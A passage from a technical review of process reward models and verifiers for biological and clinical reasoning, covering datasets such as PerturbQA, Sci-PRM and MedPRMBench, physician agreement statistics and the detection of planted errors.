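*rbio1* (Istrate, Milletari and colleagues, 2025) uses the third substitute. Its questions come from PerturbQA, a benchmark based on experiments in four human cell lines. In each experiment, researchers reduced one gene's activity (a *knockdown*) and measured the activity of the others. A typical question is whether knocking down the gene AARS in HepG2, a liver cancer line, changes the activity of ATAD2B.

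A language model with 3 billion parameters writes its reasoning and answers yes or no. With a *hard* verifier, the answer scores 1 if it matches the experimental result and 0 if it doesn't. With a *soft* verifier, the answer's score is the probability that a small neural network assigns to it. If the network gives a change a probability of 0.8, "yes" scores 0.8 and "no" presumably scores 0.2.

The table gives averages over the four cell lines. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on pairs with a real change and the accuracy on pairs without one.

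| Method | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained language model | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| SUMMER, which adds retrieved knowledge to the prompt | 0.695 | 0.799 |
| rbio1, soft verifier | 0.669 | 0.855 |
| rbio1, experimental results | 0.750 | 0.883 |

The soft verifier thus achieves about 84% of the F1 gain from real results. Prompting the model to evaluate each step raises the two rbio1 F1 scores to 0.714 and 0.786.

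The network learned from experiments, so the method extends existing data but doesn't replace it. In one test, the team trained the network on three cell lines and used its predictions for the fourth as rewards. The resulting models did about as well on F1 as models trained on real results. But where the network is wrong about a pair of genes, the language model learns the same mistake. Biohub's *Reasoning with cells*, which describes a version that learned from a larger cell model, acknowledges that soft outcomes can produce an inaccurate model.

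The soft reward falls on the yes or no, not on the steps. Small extra rewards cover the format and naming the genes. Istrate and colleagues also tried rewards based on Gene Ontology, which come closer to checking the reasoning. One of them is

keyword reward = (database keywords that the model's gene facts contain) / (all database keywords for the question)

A model that mentions three of four keywords earns 0.75. As with Kansal and Jha's path reward, a chain that denies a fact can score as high as one that states it. The gene facts also share a single score, so it can't be used to identify which one is false. With a related Gene Ontology reward, the model found more real effects but also raised more false alarms. Training with that reward helped when it came before training on experimental results and hurt when it came after.

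Later work also mostly rewards outcomes. *PertMind* (2026) scores the predicted change in a gene (up, down or none) and the predicted changes in related pathways. The model must also explain the mechanism and mark unsupported statements as inference, but the explanation doesn't affect the reward.

### Step labels without biologists

Step-level work in biology is scarce. A search of arXiv for biological PRMs published since June 2025 found only two, DC-W2S and BioPRM. The search didn't cover PubMed, so there may be others.

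Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, generated 351,000 chains for PerturbQA questions, with about 4.2 million steps. Biologists labelled none of them. Instead, a 32-billion-parameter language model judges each step under three different prompts, and three smaller models each add a rollout label based on eight continuations, with a threshold of about half. The majority of these votes sets the final label, and the team measures how far the voters agree:

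agreement = 1 − variance of the votes

With six votes, the agreement is 1 if all are the same, 0.86 if one differs and 0.75 if they split evenly. The team also averages the agreement over the 20 most similar steps, then uses both figures to decide which chains and labels to train on.

The team tested the PRM on RPE1, a cell line kept out of its training. When the PRM chose the best of eight chains for each question about that line, the F1 was 64.0, compared with 55.6 for majority voting and 57.6 for a PRM trained on Lightman and colleagues' mathematics labels. (The paper's appendix gives 68.5 for RPE1, but that is the average over all four lines.) Training on a selected set of 100,000 chains worked about as well as training on the full 351,000, so the filter greatly reduces the amount of training without improving the answers much.

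Chan and colleagues warn that a model which invents a plausible pathway and guesses the right answer may be more dangerous than one that is plainly wrong. Their test can't show whether the PRM catches such a chain, because it scores only final answers. All the voters belong to the same family of models, and every vote uses the correct answer, so they could easily make the same mistake. The final answer also counts as the last step of each chain, so some of the gain may come from a PRM that has learned which answers tend to be right.

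### Planted errors in laboratory protocols

*BioPRM* (Shao, Ling and colleagues, 2026) checks the instructions for an experiment rather than an argument about its result. Each step consists of an action, the objects involved and settings such as a temperature. Language models altered published protocols to create four kinds of error: a wrong action, a wrong object, a wrong setting, or a missing prerequisite. Reviewers with biological training checked the protocols the team had collected, but not those from an existing dataset.

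The PRM scores each step from two vectors, one for the text up to that step and one for the whole protocol. On a test set of 11,701 steps, 11.5% of them wrong, it scored as follows:

| Verifier | F1 for finding wrong steps |
|---|---|
| BioPRM | 76.9 |
| Best general language model tested | 57.7 |
| VersaPRM, trained on synthetic chains from several subjects | 39.7 |
| Med-PRM, adapted to the format | 26.2 |

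BioPRM had an advantage because it trained on errors made the same way as the test errors. It did much better on wrong actions (F1 of 84.6) than on missing prerequisites (60.0), which depend most on the rest of the procedure. It found only 49% of the missing prerequisites. Shao and colleagues say that a consistent text doesn't guarantee a successful experiment.

### Sci-PRM: chains that call tools

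A verifier trained on several sciences could learn from fields where programs can check more. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) covers mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, but checks only answers. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-PRM*, a different team from the one behind PULSE, score the steps, including those that call scientific software. Their 17,818 chains come from five areas:

| Area | Chains | Main tools |
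|---|---|---|
| Biology | 5,000 | Python scripts that query online databases and sequence tools |
| Earth science | 5,000 | Web search |
| Chemistry | 4,000 | RDKit |
| General science | 2,818 | Web search and Python |
| Physics | 1,000 | SymPy |

The program generates and labels a chain as follows:

1. A commercial language model writes a step. If it needs a tool, it writes the code or the search query.
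2. The program pauses the model and runs the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a limit of 300 seconds, or fetches the top five search results.
3. The program adds the output to the chain, including any error message, and the model continues.
4. A step gets 0 if its code fails or runs out of time, or if its search finds nothing.
5. The remaining steps get rollout labels, but a language-model judge also checks the choice of tool, the inputs and the use of the output. A step that fails either test gets 0.

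The PRM has 8 billion parameters and is trained to output "Valid" or "Invalid". It evaluates code before execution, because a sequence search can take minutes and a training run may need thousands of verdicts.

The test chains come from biology, chemistry, physics and earth science. (The paper gives their number as both 1,200 and 1,500, while the parts it lists add up to 1,300.) These are F1 scores for recognising *valid* steps, in the three areas that use code:

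| Verifier | Steps with tools | Steps without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Sci-PRM | 56.2 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.9 | 78.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 53.4 | 82.9 |
| Same model before training | 49.6 | 76.9 |
| Approving every step | 42.8 | 87.4 |

The last row isn't in the paper but follows from its results for random guessing, which imply that only 27% of tool steps are valid, compared with 78% of the others. On steps without tools, every verifier in the paper scores below one that approves every step. Zhao and colleagues present the gap between the two columns as a weakness of general models, but much of it comes from these proportions. Random guessing produces a gap of 26 points, and Sci-PRM's gap is 27. On biology steps with tools, Gemini 3 Flash is ahead, at 59.8 against 53.6.

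Sci-PRM does better at choosing among eight chains:

| Method | Laboratory protocols | Proteins and molecules | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | 61.0 | 37.5 | 60.1 |
| Majority vote | 64.2 | 42.1 | 64.7 |
| Skywork reward model, no tools | 64.9 | 41.8 | 64.4 |
| Sci-PRM | 66.0 | 44.2 | 66.2 |

It beats the best alternative by between one and two points. Zhao and colleagues call Skywork a generic PRM, but its developers trained it on preference data, not step labels. A fairer comparison would be with a PRM trained on the same chains without the code and its output, but the paper doesn't include one.

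When used as the reward signal in training, Sci-PRM beat an outcome reward model (ORM) by 0.9 points on protocols and 3.7 on chemistry. The gain was far larger on proteins and molecules, from 40.2 to 54.6, but much of Sci-PRM's training data came from the same collection as that test.

### What a tool-using step proves

In one of the paper's examples, a model is trying to identify a protein's domains, the parts that fold and work as units. It writes a script that sends the sequence to InterProScan, an online service that identifies domains. The script crashes because it puts an email address in the wrong place and treats a plain-text job number as structured data. Sci-PRM correctly rejected the step before the script ran, while the same model without Sci-PRM's training accepted it.

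The model chose the right tool but called it incorrectly. Choosing an unsuitable tool would also get a label of 0, although the model would need different feedback. Zhao and colleagues describe separate labels for choosing a tool, calling it and using its output, but their data combine these into one label.

*Whether the code ran* is the easiest part to establish because the sandbox records it, but a failure may be unrelated to the reasoning. Running the tools on the protein questions took 283 seconds on average, close to the 300-second limit, so some sound steps probably got 0 because a server was slow.

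*Whether the model read the output correctly* is harder to judge. When Sci-PRM scores a step that contains code, it sees the previous step's output but not the current one's, so it can't catch a misreading until later. Seeing the output raised the untrained model's accuracy on the protein tool steps from 51%, with the code alone, to 86%. Sci-PRM reached 76% without running any code, one point more than it would have scored by rejecting every step.

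The judge's opinion and the chain's outcome determine whether the tool counts as the right one, but neither tests the tool itself.

Sci-PRM also judges whether papers found by web search are genuine. One search result paired the title of a paper about winds around Antarctica with the DOI (permanent identifier) of a paper about water vapour, and Sci-PRM detected the mismatch. Overall, it caught 88% of false references but also rejected 46% of genuine ones. Looking up the DOI would check exactly whether it matches the title.

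### A step that is true in muscle and false in liver

Suppose the question is whether knocking down the gene SLC2A4 in liver cells would sharply reduce the glucose they take up after a dose of insulin. A model writes:

1. SLC2A4 carries the instructions for GLUT4, a protein that lets glucose into cells.
2. Insulin increases glucose uptake by moving GLUT4 to the cell surface.
3. The knockdown will therefore sharply reduce glucose uptake in these liver cells.

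Step 2 is standard textbook biology for muscle and fat, and a database of gene functions would support it. But liver cells make very little GLUT4 and take in glucose mainly through another protein, GLUT2, which doesn't need insulin to bring it to the surface, so step 3 is wrong.

A sequence search would confirm step 1 but would not reveal the problem, because liver and muscle cells carry the same gene. A predictive model trained on muscle and fat cells could approve step 3 with high confidence. The held-out test of rbio1 relies on the same kind of prediction, using data from some cell lines to predict results in another that has no data.

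Calling a tool wouldn't necessarily help either. A script could run without error and return the right entry from a suitable database, and the model could report that entry accurately, but the conclusion about liver would still be false.

A better check would be to look up how much GLUT4 liver cells make. A value near zero would be good grounds for rejecting step 3, but a high value would not be enough to accept it, because a cell can make a protein without depending on it. Accepting the step would still require doing the knockdown in liver cells.

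## How far physicians agree on a step, and verifiers with physicians

Experiments can't settle most steps in a diagnosis, so researchers often ask physicians whether a step is right, but physicians sometimes disagree. If a verifier matches a physician on 80% of steps, that is a poor result if a second physician would match the first on 95%, but a decent one if the second would also match on only 80%.

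### Physicians compared with one another

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the *MedPRMBench* test set by planting errors in sound medical reasoning chains. Two physicians independently marked the steps of 1,000 chains and agreed on 84.7% of the 5,763 steps, with a kappa of 0.69.

These two figures imply a chance agreement of about 50%, so the physicians must have marked close to half of the steps as wrong. Errors would be much rarer in most real chains. If each physician had marked only 10% of the steps as wrong and they had still agreed on 84.7%, kappa would have been 0.15.

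Both physicians also started from the same list of proposed errors, and any label a physician left unchanged counted as that physician's own. Two physicians who accepted every proposal without much thought would have agreed perfectly, so agreement would probably be lower between physicians who started without a list.

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses 194 cases from the notes of a hospital emergency department. Each case lists three to five possible diagnoses and then adds evidence piece by piece, such as a laboratory result or a scan. Two emergency physicians separately scored how each new piece changed the likelihood of a diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely), and a third settled their disagreements.

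The two physicians gave the same score only 52.6% of the time. If their scores were distributed similarly across the five options, chance alone would produce at least 20% agreement, so kappa could be no higher than 0.41. Yet their judgements of the final diagnosis had a rank correlation of 0.766, where 1 means an identical order.

Many of the disagreements may therefore have been about how much a finding counts. One physician might give a fast pulse +1 for a blood clot in the lung, while another gives it 0 because fever or dehydration can also raise the pulse. Both might still rank the clot first. Mehandru and colleagues cite similar figures from Brodeur and colleagues, whose physicians scored lists of possible diagnoses from emergency notes and gave the same score 54% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51.

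Agreement also depends on the kind of step. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), a different team from those behind PULSE and Sci-PRM, measured it at six stages of reasoning in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. In the hardest part of their benchmark, a model reads a patient's laboratory report and must identify the clinical problem itself. For a patient with fatty liver disease, it might have to notice the abnormal results, calculate a liver scarring score, find the guideline that explains the score, place the patient in a risk group and recommend next steps.

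Physicians broke each expected answer into small criteria. Three senior physicians who hadn't helped write them then judged whether one model's answers met 1,296 of these criteria. The table gives each physician's kappa against a reference built from the other two, with a fourth physician deciding where those two disagreed. The last column compares an automatic grader with the majority of the three.

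| Stage | Judgements | Physicians' kappa, range | Physicians' mean | Grader's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant information | 174 | 0.67–0.85 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Calculation | 120 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Matching evidence to the problem | 318 | 0.64–0.81 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Applying evidence to the patient | 153 | 0.48–0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Recommending next steps | 234 | 0.61–0.64 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
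| Avoiding critical errors | 297 | 0.81–0.94 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| All stages | 1,296 | 0.77–0.84 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

Zhao and colleagues report that agreement was lowest on applying evidence to the patient, but the low score at that stage, 0.48, came from one physician. The other two each scored 0.69 there and lower on recommendations, so physicians seem to disagree just as much about recommendations.

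The raters had an easier task than judging a step from scratch, because they had written criteria for what a good answer should contain and only had to decide whether the text met them. Physicians who also had to decide what the right recommendation was would probably disagree more.

The benchmark's models look weakest at making recommendations, but physicians are also least sure how to score that stage, which makes the low scores harder to interpret. All ten models answered at least 97% of the benchmark's guideline questions correctly. On the laboratory reports, they earned an average of 77% of the points for identifying relevant information but only 16% of the points for recommendations.

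### Verifiers compared with physicians

The automatic grader is a language model that reads the question, answer and criteria, and marks each criterion as met or not met. Its overall kappa of 0.86 is higher than the physicians' average of 0.81, but Zhao and colleagues warn against treating its higher scores on the two evidence stages as an advantage over physicians. The answers met few of the criteria for matching evidence, which makes the estimate for that stage imprecise, and the criteria for applying evidence were hard to judge consistently. A language-model grader may also share biases with the models it grades. Zhao and colleagues recommend using the grader as an approximation under the tested criteria, not as a substitute for physicians.

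The detailed results support this caution. At the stage of applying evidence, the grader differed from its reference in 23 of 153 judgements, while the physicians differed from theirs in 24, 24 and 43. The grader's lead at that stage therefore comes almost entirely from one physician's low score.

The grader falls below the physicians' average only at the critical-errors stage. The grader and the majority agreed on 14 critical errors and disagreed on six other judgements, according to a back-calculation from the published scores. One or two changed verdicts could noticeably move the kappa for this stage, so it is weak evidence for trusting or rejecting the grader on safety.

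Yun and colleagues' comparison is closer to ordinary step checking because their raters judged whole steps of a chain without a list of expected content. They chose three easy questions and three hard ones, and counted a question as easy if Llama 3.1 8B answered it correctly more than 10% of the time. Each question had five chains, for a total of 180 steps. The table gives the Pearson correlation between each kind of label and the raters' verdicts, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear relation.

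| Source of step labels | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with retrieved documents | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Soft rollout labels | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Hard rollout labels | 0.70 | 0.31 |

The judge's advantage on hard questions is large, which fits the earlier argument that a weak model's continuations make sound steps look bad. But this result comes from only three questions. If half of the 180 steps came from hard questions and all were independent, the 95% interval around 0.71 would be about 0.59 to 0.80. The real uncertainty is greater because five chains on the same question tend to repeat the same mistakes.

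The correlations also describe the training labels, which Gemini produced with access to the answer key. They don't measure how well the trained PRM agrees with experts when it doesn't have the key.

Similar scoring rules may also have helped. The raters had to reject any later step that relied on a critical error, and Gemini had to reject any explanation that didn't match the correct answer. Both rules push the last steps of a wrong chain towards 0, whatever the documents contain.

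Two senior medical students did the rating. A physician with four years of clinical experience reviewed all their verdicts and settled disagreements. Yun and colleagues don't report how often the students agreed with each other, so one can't tell whether 0.71 is close to what a second human team would achieve.

The human review in PULSE provides even less information about agreement. Two graduate students checked labels that a GPT model had already assigned and found over 95% of them accurate in a sample of steps from chains with right answers. Wrong steps are probably uncommon in such chains, and if only 4% of steps were wrong, a program that approved every step would be 96% accurate.

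*ER-Reason* tests language models as reasoners, but a verifier would need the same skill of judging what a finding does to a diagnosis. The benchmark scores them with weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement according to its size:

penalty = |physician's score − model's score| / 4

Weighted kappa compares a model's total penalty for disagreeing with the physicians to the total expected by chance. If the physicians gave a step +2, a model that gives it +1 gets a penalty of 0.25, and one that gives it −2 gets a penalty of 1. Eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, had weighted kappas between 0.54 and 0.69 against the physicians' agreed scores.

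Mehandru and colleagues argue that a model should agree with physicians at least as well as physicians agree with one another. They report exact agreement between the physicians' scores instead of weighted kappa, so the model's weighted kappa of 0.69 can't be compared directly with a figure for physicians. The final rankings are easier to compare. The best model's ranking correlated at 0.63 with the physicians' agreed ranking, below the correlation of 0.766 between the two physicians' rankings.

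### Why the figures can't be ranked

It would be wrong to read these results as a league table. The studies differ in almost every respect that affects the number:

| Comparison | What the raters or verifier judged | What they had beforehand | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, physicians | Steps in chains with planted errors | A list of proposed errors | One other physician | 84.7%, kappa 0.69 |
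| Mehandru and colleagues, physicians | Effect of a finding on a diagnosis | The case and the possible diagnoses | One other physician | 52.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues, physicians | One model's answers | Written criteria | Two physicians, with a fourth to break ties | Kappa 0.81 |
| Zhao and colleagues, grader | The same answers | Written criteria | Majority of three physicians | Kappa 0.86 |
| Yun and colleagues, labelling judge | Steps in chains sampled from a model | Documents and the correct answer | Two students and a physician | Correlation 0.71–0.74 |

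The choice of statistic alone can change how strong agreement appears. Suppose experts mark 20 of 100 steps as wrong, and a verifier marks the same 20 plus 20 others. The raw agreement is 80%, the Pearson correlation is 0.61 and kappa is 0.55.

For yes-or-no labels, correlation and kappa are equal only when both sides mark the same number of steps as sound. With scores between 0 and 1, they can differ much more. If a soft label is 0.3 for every sound step and 0.1 for every unsound one, its correlation with the experts is 1, but a developer who accepted only steps above 0.5 would reject them all.

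The reference matters just as much. Imagine that half of all steps are wrong and that every physician judges 90% of steps correctly, with independent mistakes. Two physicians then agree on

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of steps

A majority of three physicians is right 97.2% of the time, because their separate slips tend to cancel out. One more physician would agree with that majority on

0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028 = 88% of steps

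Kappa rises from 0.64 to 0.76 even though no one's judgment has improved. This increase is about as large as the gap between the 0.69 Zheng and colleagues found with single physicians and the 0.81 Zhao and colleagues found with a panel. Zhao and colleagues at least compared the physicians and the grader against similar references, since two physicians with a tie-breaker reach the same verdict as a majority of three.

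By the same arithmetic, a verifier can agree with physicians more often than they agree with one another. A perfect verifier would match each of these imaginary physicians on 90% of steps, while two of them would match each other on only 82%. A verifier that exceeds the agreement between physicians may therefore be better than a single physician, or it may have been compared with a reference that is easier to match.

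Agreement can look better on planted errors than on errors in ordinary model output. Planted errors are common by design, which raises kappa, and each is a deliberate change that a careful reader has a fair chance of spotting. A model's own mistakes are often vaguer, such as a slightly overconfident conclusion, so two readers can more easily disagree about whether to count them.

Seeing someone else's judgement first also raises agreement. *ER-Reason* measures this in models, not people. When Mehandru and colleagues showed each model the physician's one-sentence reason for the current score, weighted kappa rose by 0.10 to 0.18, although the reasons added no new clinical facts about the patient. A physician given a proposed label, or a judge given the correct answer, may be drawn towards it in a similar way.

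### Mistakes and legitimate differences

Some disagreements are mistakes. If one physician accepts the amoxicillin step in the throat case and another rejects it, the first has probably overlooked the line about anaphylaxis and would change the verdict on rereading the record. The few disagreements about calculations in the laboratory reports, three or four per physician in 120 judgements, are probably similar slips. A second reader or a majority vote will catch many of these mistakes.

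Other disagreements would remain after any amount of rereading because medicine allows more than one sound choice. A patient with a streptococcal throat infection who can't take penicillin might receive clindamycin or azithromycin, and physicians may differ over which to try first. Zheng and colleagues point out that guidelines for early-stage cancer may support both surgery and precisely targeted radiation, and they say that a PRM should give high scores to correct steps leading to either treatment.

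Written criteria can lead raters to mark a legitimate difference as an error. Zhao and colleagues based their criteria mostly on Chinese guidelines and acknowledge that answers following equivalent international guidance may not have received credit. A rater who fails such an answer may have applied the criterion correctly, even though the advice is sound.

The agreement figures don't separate differences of clinical judgement from misread evidence. In *ER-Reason*, a split between +1 and +2 is more likely to be a difference of judgement, while a split between +2 and −2 suggests that someone misread the evidence. A third physician's decision replaces either split with one score. Showing each rater the other's reasons and asking again would be a better test. If the disagreement disappears, it probably came from a mistake. If both raters can defend their verdicts with evidence that fits the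 patient, the dataset should keep both verdicts.

Zheng and colleagues handled contested cases differently, accepting a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it. They dropped 1,600 of the 14,982 candidate questions whose corrections failed this vote. The rule presumably removed some physicians' mistakes, but it would also have removed cases where the physician relied on knowledge the models lacked and cases with two acceptable answers. The remaining labels should be easier to match for verifiers built from similar language models.

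Another approach is to write some of the permitted variation into the reference. *BrainTRACE* (Lan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) divides each of 70 brain-scan cases into six steps, from locating an abnormality through its changes over time to a final assessment. Its scoring rules for open answers distinguish facts an answer must contain, facts it may contain and statements that contradict the record, so an answer can be fuller than the reference without being wrong. A specialist reviewed the question, the reference and the scoring rules for every step. If only one person does this, that person's judgement still determines which variations are acceptable and which are errors.

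A single majority label doesn't show how divided physicians are. Suppose ten physicians judge a step that recommends surgery for an early cancer, and six accept it while four would start with radiation. The majority label is 1, the same as for a step that all ten accept. Under the usual training loss, a PRM that scores the surgery step 0.60 has a loss of 0.51, and one that scores it 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. Training on the majority label therefore pushes the PRM's score toward 1 even though physicians are split.

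Keeping all ten verdicts reverses this. The average loss is then 0.67 for a score of 0.60 and 1.85 for a score of 0.99, so training favours the score that reflects the split. But a doctor who sees 0.60 still can't tell whether physicians disagree about the step or the PRM is unsure about a step they all agree on. The doctor should discuss both treatments with the patient in the first case and check the step in the second.

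## Whether verifiers find errors planted in clinical reasoning

Researchers can avoid some disputes about what counts as an error by planting the errors themselves. They take a chain that experts accept, make one step wrong, and see whether a verifier marks that step. In the throat case, a sound chain might note the anaphylaxis and recommend azithromycin, and researchers could plant an error by changing the drug to amoxicillin.

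Planting errors works only if the original chain is sound and the change actually introduces an error. In formal logic, a program can confirm both. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start from a verified symbolic chain, change one step, recompute the later steps and verify that the changed step doesn't follow from the earlier ones. Clinical errors can't be proved this way. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a language model checks that each planted error is of the intended type and could plausibly change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and clinicians also review the errors.

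The unchanged original also serves as a control. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors in the logs of AI agents that work with patient records, and measured

discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of sound originals flagged

Judges that saw only the agent's final answer flagged 56% of the sound runs. When an error left the answer unchanged, they flagged the faulty run about as often as the original, so their discrimination was close to zero (−0.01). Judges that also saw the agent's actions and the data from the patient record had a discrimination of 0.81 on the same kind of error and flagged 7% of the sound runs.

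### Building MedPRMBench

Zheng and colleagues plant errors in whole reasoning chains. They built MedPRMBench in six stages:

1. They pooled about 226,000 questions from seven collections, including MedQA and MedMCQA, and kept those that GPT-4o-mini got wrong in at least half of eight attempts.
2. One collection, MedCaseReasoning, came with reasoning by experts. For the other six, three language models took turns writing a chain until one reached the right answer.
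3. They turned each model-written chain into a *blueprint*, a small graph that leads from the evidence to the conclusion. As in MedCEG, a program kept only triples that at least two of three models had extracted. For all chains, they also marked which steps matter for safety and which ones later steps depend on.
4. A language model decided which of 14 error types suited the question, and a program picked one to three of them. Language models then rewrote the chain to include the errors.
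5. A program compared the two versions to find which steps had really changed.
6. Physicians reviewed the original reasoning and the error labels.

The test set has 6,500 questions and 113,910 step labels, and each question comes with a sound chain and a corrupted one. Another 6,870 questions are for training. Corrupted chains average 9.6 steps, of which 3.3 are wrong.

The 86 physicians all work at top-tier Chinese hospitals, and for nearly every question, one physician labelled it and another checked the result. They found errors in the original reasoning, which was meant to be sound, in 12.2% of records. The rate was 17.7% for expert-written chains and 5.3% for model-written ones. A language model then rewrote the faulty steps to match the physicians' corrections.

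### Counting false alarms

The benchmark's main measure is PRMScore, which gives equal weight to recognising wrong steps and recognising correct ones:

F1 for wrong steps = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

F1 for correct steps = 2 × accepted / (2 × accepted + missed + false alarms)

PRMScore = average of the two

"Caught" counts wrong steps marked wrong, "missed" counts wrong steps marked correct, "accepted" counts correct steps marked correct, and "false alarms" counts correct steps marked wrong. Only the corrupted chains contribute to the score.

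QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, found 85.7% of the wrong steps, more than any other verifier in the table below, but accepted only 15.9% of the correct ones. Zheng and colleagues report that a verifier that approves everything has a PRMScore of 38.5, which implies that about 374 in every 1,000 steps are wrong. Among 1,000 such steps, QwQ-32B would catch 321 errors and miss 53, and it would accept 100 correct steps and reject 526. Its F1 scores would be 0.53 for wrong steps and 0.26 for correct ones, giving a PRMScore of about 39, compared with about 49 for tossing a coin at each step.

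| Verifier | Wrong steps found | Correct steps accepted | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM trained on MedPRMBench | 75.7% | 95.2% | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 74.3% | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5% | 69.1% | 73.7 |
| Med-PRM, as released | 83.8% | 39.9% | 56.1 |
| Meditron3-8B, a medical model | 9.7% | 96.4% | 46.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.7% | 15.9% | 39.0 |

GPT-5.4 was the best of 20 general and medical language models prompted to judge the steps. The PRM trained on the benchmark, which started from Qwen3-8B, did better overall because it raised far fewer false alarms, although GPT-5.4 found slightly more of the wrong steps. The PRM also caught the *first* wrong step in a chain more often (92.3% against 83.0%).

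Med-PRM's low score may understate its ability. It was trained to judge steps alongside retrieved documents, but Zheng and colleagues describe no document search in their test, so it probably had no documents to use.

False alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where errors should be rarer. If 50 of 1,000 steps were wrong and the rates in the table stayed the same, GPT-5.4 would flag about 40 wrong steps and 244 correct ones, so about one flag in seven would be right. The trained PRM would flag 38 wrong steps and 46 correct ones.

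PRMs with similarly high PRMScores can differ in how they trade missed errors against false alarms. A PRM trained from Qwen3-4B scored 86.4, almost the same as the 8-billion-parameter version. It found 83.0% of the wrong steps but raised a false alarm in 6.0% of the sound chains, compared with 2.0% for the larger model.

### Missing checks are the hardest to find

The trained PRM's results vary widely by type of error:

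| Planted change | Share of these errors found |
|---|---|
| Alter a number | 97.5% |
| Dismiss reasonable alternatives | 96.8% |
| Add a distracting detail | 95.5% |
| Add an unnecessary step | 94.6% |
| Argue in a circle | 91.5% |
| Invent a finding | 86.4% |
| Confidently contradict the case | 86.3% |
| Leave out possible diagnoses | 84.9% |
| Ignore the patient's circumstances | 81.0% |
| Reverse cause or timing | 73.6% |
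| Contradict an earlier step | 71.3% |
| Remove a safety check | 68.8% |
| Replace a medical fact | 67.2% |
| Skip a prerequisite | 53.4% |

In one example of a skipped prerequisite, a woman with a suspected blood clot in her lung needs a scan with injected contrast, which can harm the kidneys. Her last kidney test was three months ago. The sound chain includes repeating the test and checking for earlier reactions to contrast. The corrupted chain states that she has no known allergies and goes straight to the scan. Nothing in that step is obviously false, so detecting the error requires knowing what should be done before the scan.

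The amoxicillin step could belong to any of the three hardest types. Zheng and colleagues give prescribing amoxicillin to a patient with a penicillin allergy as an example of a wrong medical fact, but they also list ignored allergies under safety, and prescribing without checking for allergies under prerequisites.

Training PRMs on examples of these errors helps them find more. The team compared PRMs trained with and without examples of each type, keeping the training sets the same size. With the examples, PRMs found 7.4 percentage points more of the skipped prerequisites and 20.2 points more of the missing safety checks. False alarms on sound chains rose by 1.3 and 1.6 points, respectively. PRMScore barely changed in either case, so a developer tracking only that score would have missed the large improvement in detecting missing safety checks.

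Other studies also found that graders miss omissions. Ghafouri cites a study by Fox and colleagues in which judges of AI-written clinical notes detected added or altered content but did little better than chance on omissions. In Ghafouri's own test, the benchmark's original grader passed all 38 runs from which she had deleted a required laboratory check.

### What the physicians' review added

To measure the value of the review, Zheng and colleagues trained the same model on reviewed and unreviewed data, three times each:

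| Training data | PRMScore | Wrong steps found | Sound chains with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed | 86.5 | 76.7% | 2.1% |
| Unreviewed | 84.8 | 70.1% | 5.6% |

The review improved both kinds of result, which is hard to achieve by making a verifier stricter or more lenient. Some of the gain may come from the verifier learning the reviewers' habits, because the test labels went through the same review.

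The physicians' corrections in the reviewed data had also passed the two-of-three model vote, in which the models were told to reject criticism that seemed too strict or a matter of preference. The ablation therefore measures the combined effect of physician review and this filter.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both voted on the corrections and later took the test. Any advantage this gave them was uneven, since GPT-5.4 came first among the nine leading commercial and open models and Gemini came last, scoring 63.6.

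### Transfer to and from mathematics

The PRM trained on MedPRMBench also works on mathematics, although its training included no mathematical step labels. On ProcessBench it scored 55.3, compared with 10.8 before the training. On PRMBench, a mathematics benchmark whose nine error types were the starting point for the medical list, its score rose to 64.3 from 29.6. It ranked fourth of ten PRMs on both benchmarks, and the other nine had been trained on mathematics.

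Of the mathematics process reward models (PRMs) tested on MedPRMBench, the one that Zhang and colleagues trained at Qwen had the highest PRMScore, 62.7. It accepted 94.5% of the correct steps but found only 31.7% of the wrong ones. Two other mathematics PRMs found about 5% of the wrong steps.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that transfer is asymmetric, but how asymmetric it is depends on the test. Their medical PRM found 53.1% of the errors in ProcessBench but only 24.7% of those in PRMBench. The PRMBench figure is lower than the share of errors the Qwen PRM found in medicine.

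The starting model also matters a great deal. A PRM trained from Llama 3.1 8B on the same medical data scored slightly higher on MedPRMBench, at 87.2, but only 25.2 on ProcessBench. Qwen3 may therefore have already had much of the mathematical skill, and the medical training may have taught it to express its judgements as step labels. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of medical data from that of PRM training in general.

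### Verdicts that barely depend on the patient

A more worrying result comes from the paper's appendix, where Zheng and colleagues kept each chain but replaced its question with an unrelated one of similar length from the same collection. A verifier that compared the steps with the case should now reject many of them, but the trained PRM gave the same verdict as before on 96.7% of the steps.

The verdicts were almost as stable for the planted errors that depend most on the patient. They stayed the same for 96.6% of steps that ignored the patient's circumstances and 92.7% of steps missing a safety check.

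The chains often repeat facts from the case, so the PRM may detect some errors by comparing one step with another. Training also put little pressure on it to use the details of the question, because every chain in the training data came with the right question. But if a PRM's scores hardly change when it is given the wrong patient's record, it can't be relied on to pick up one line about anaphylaxis.

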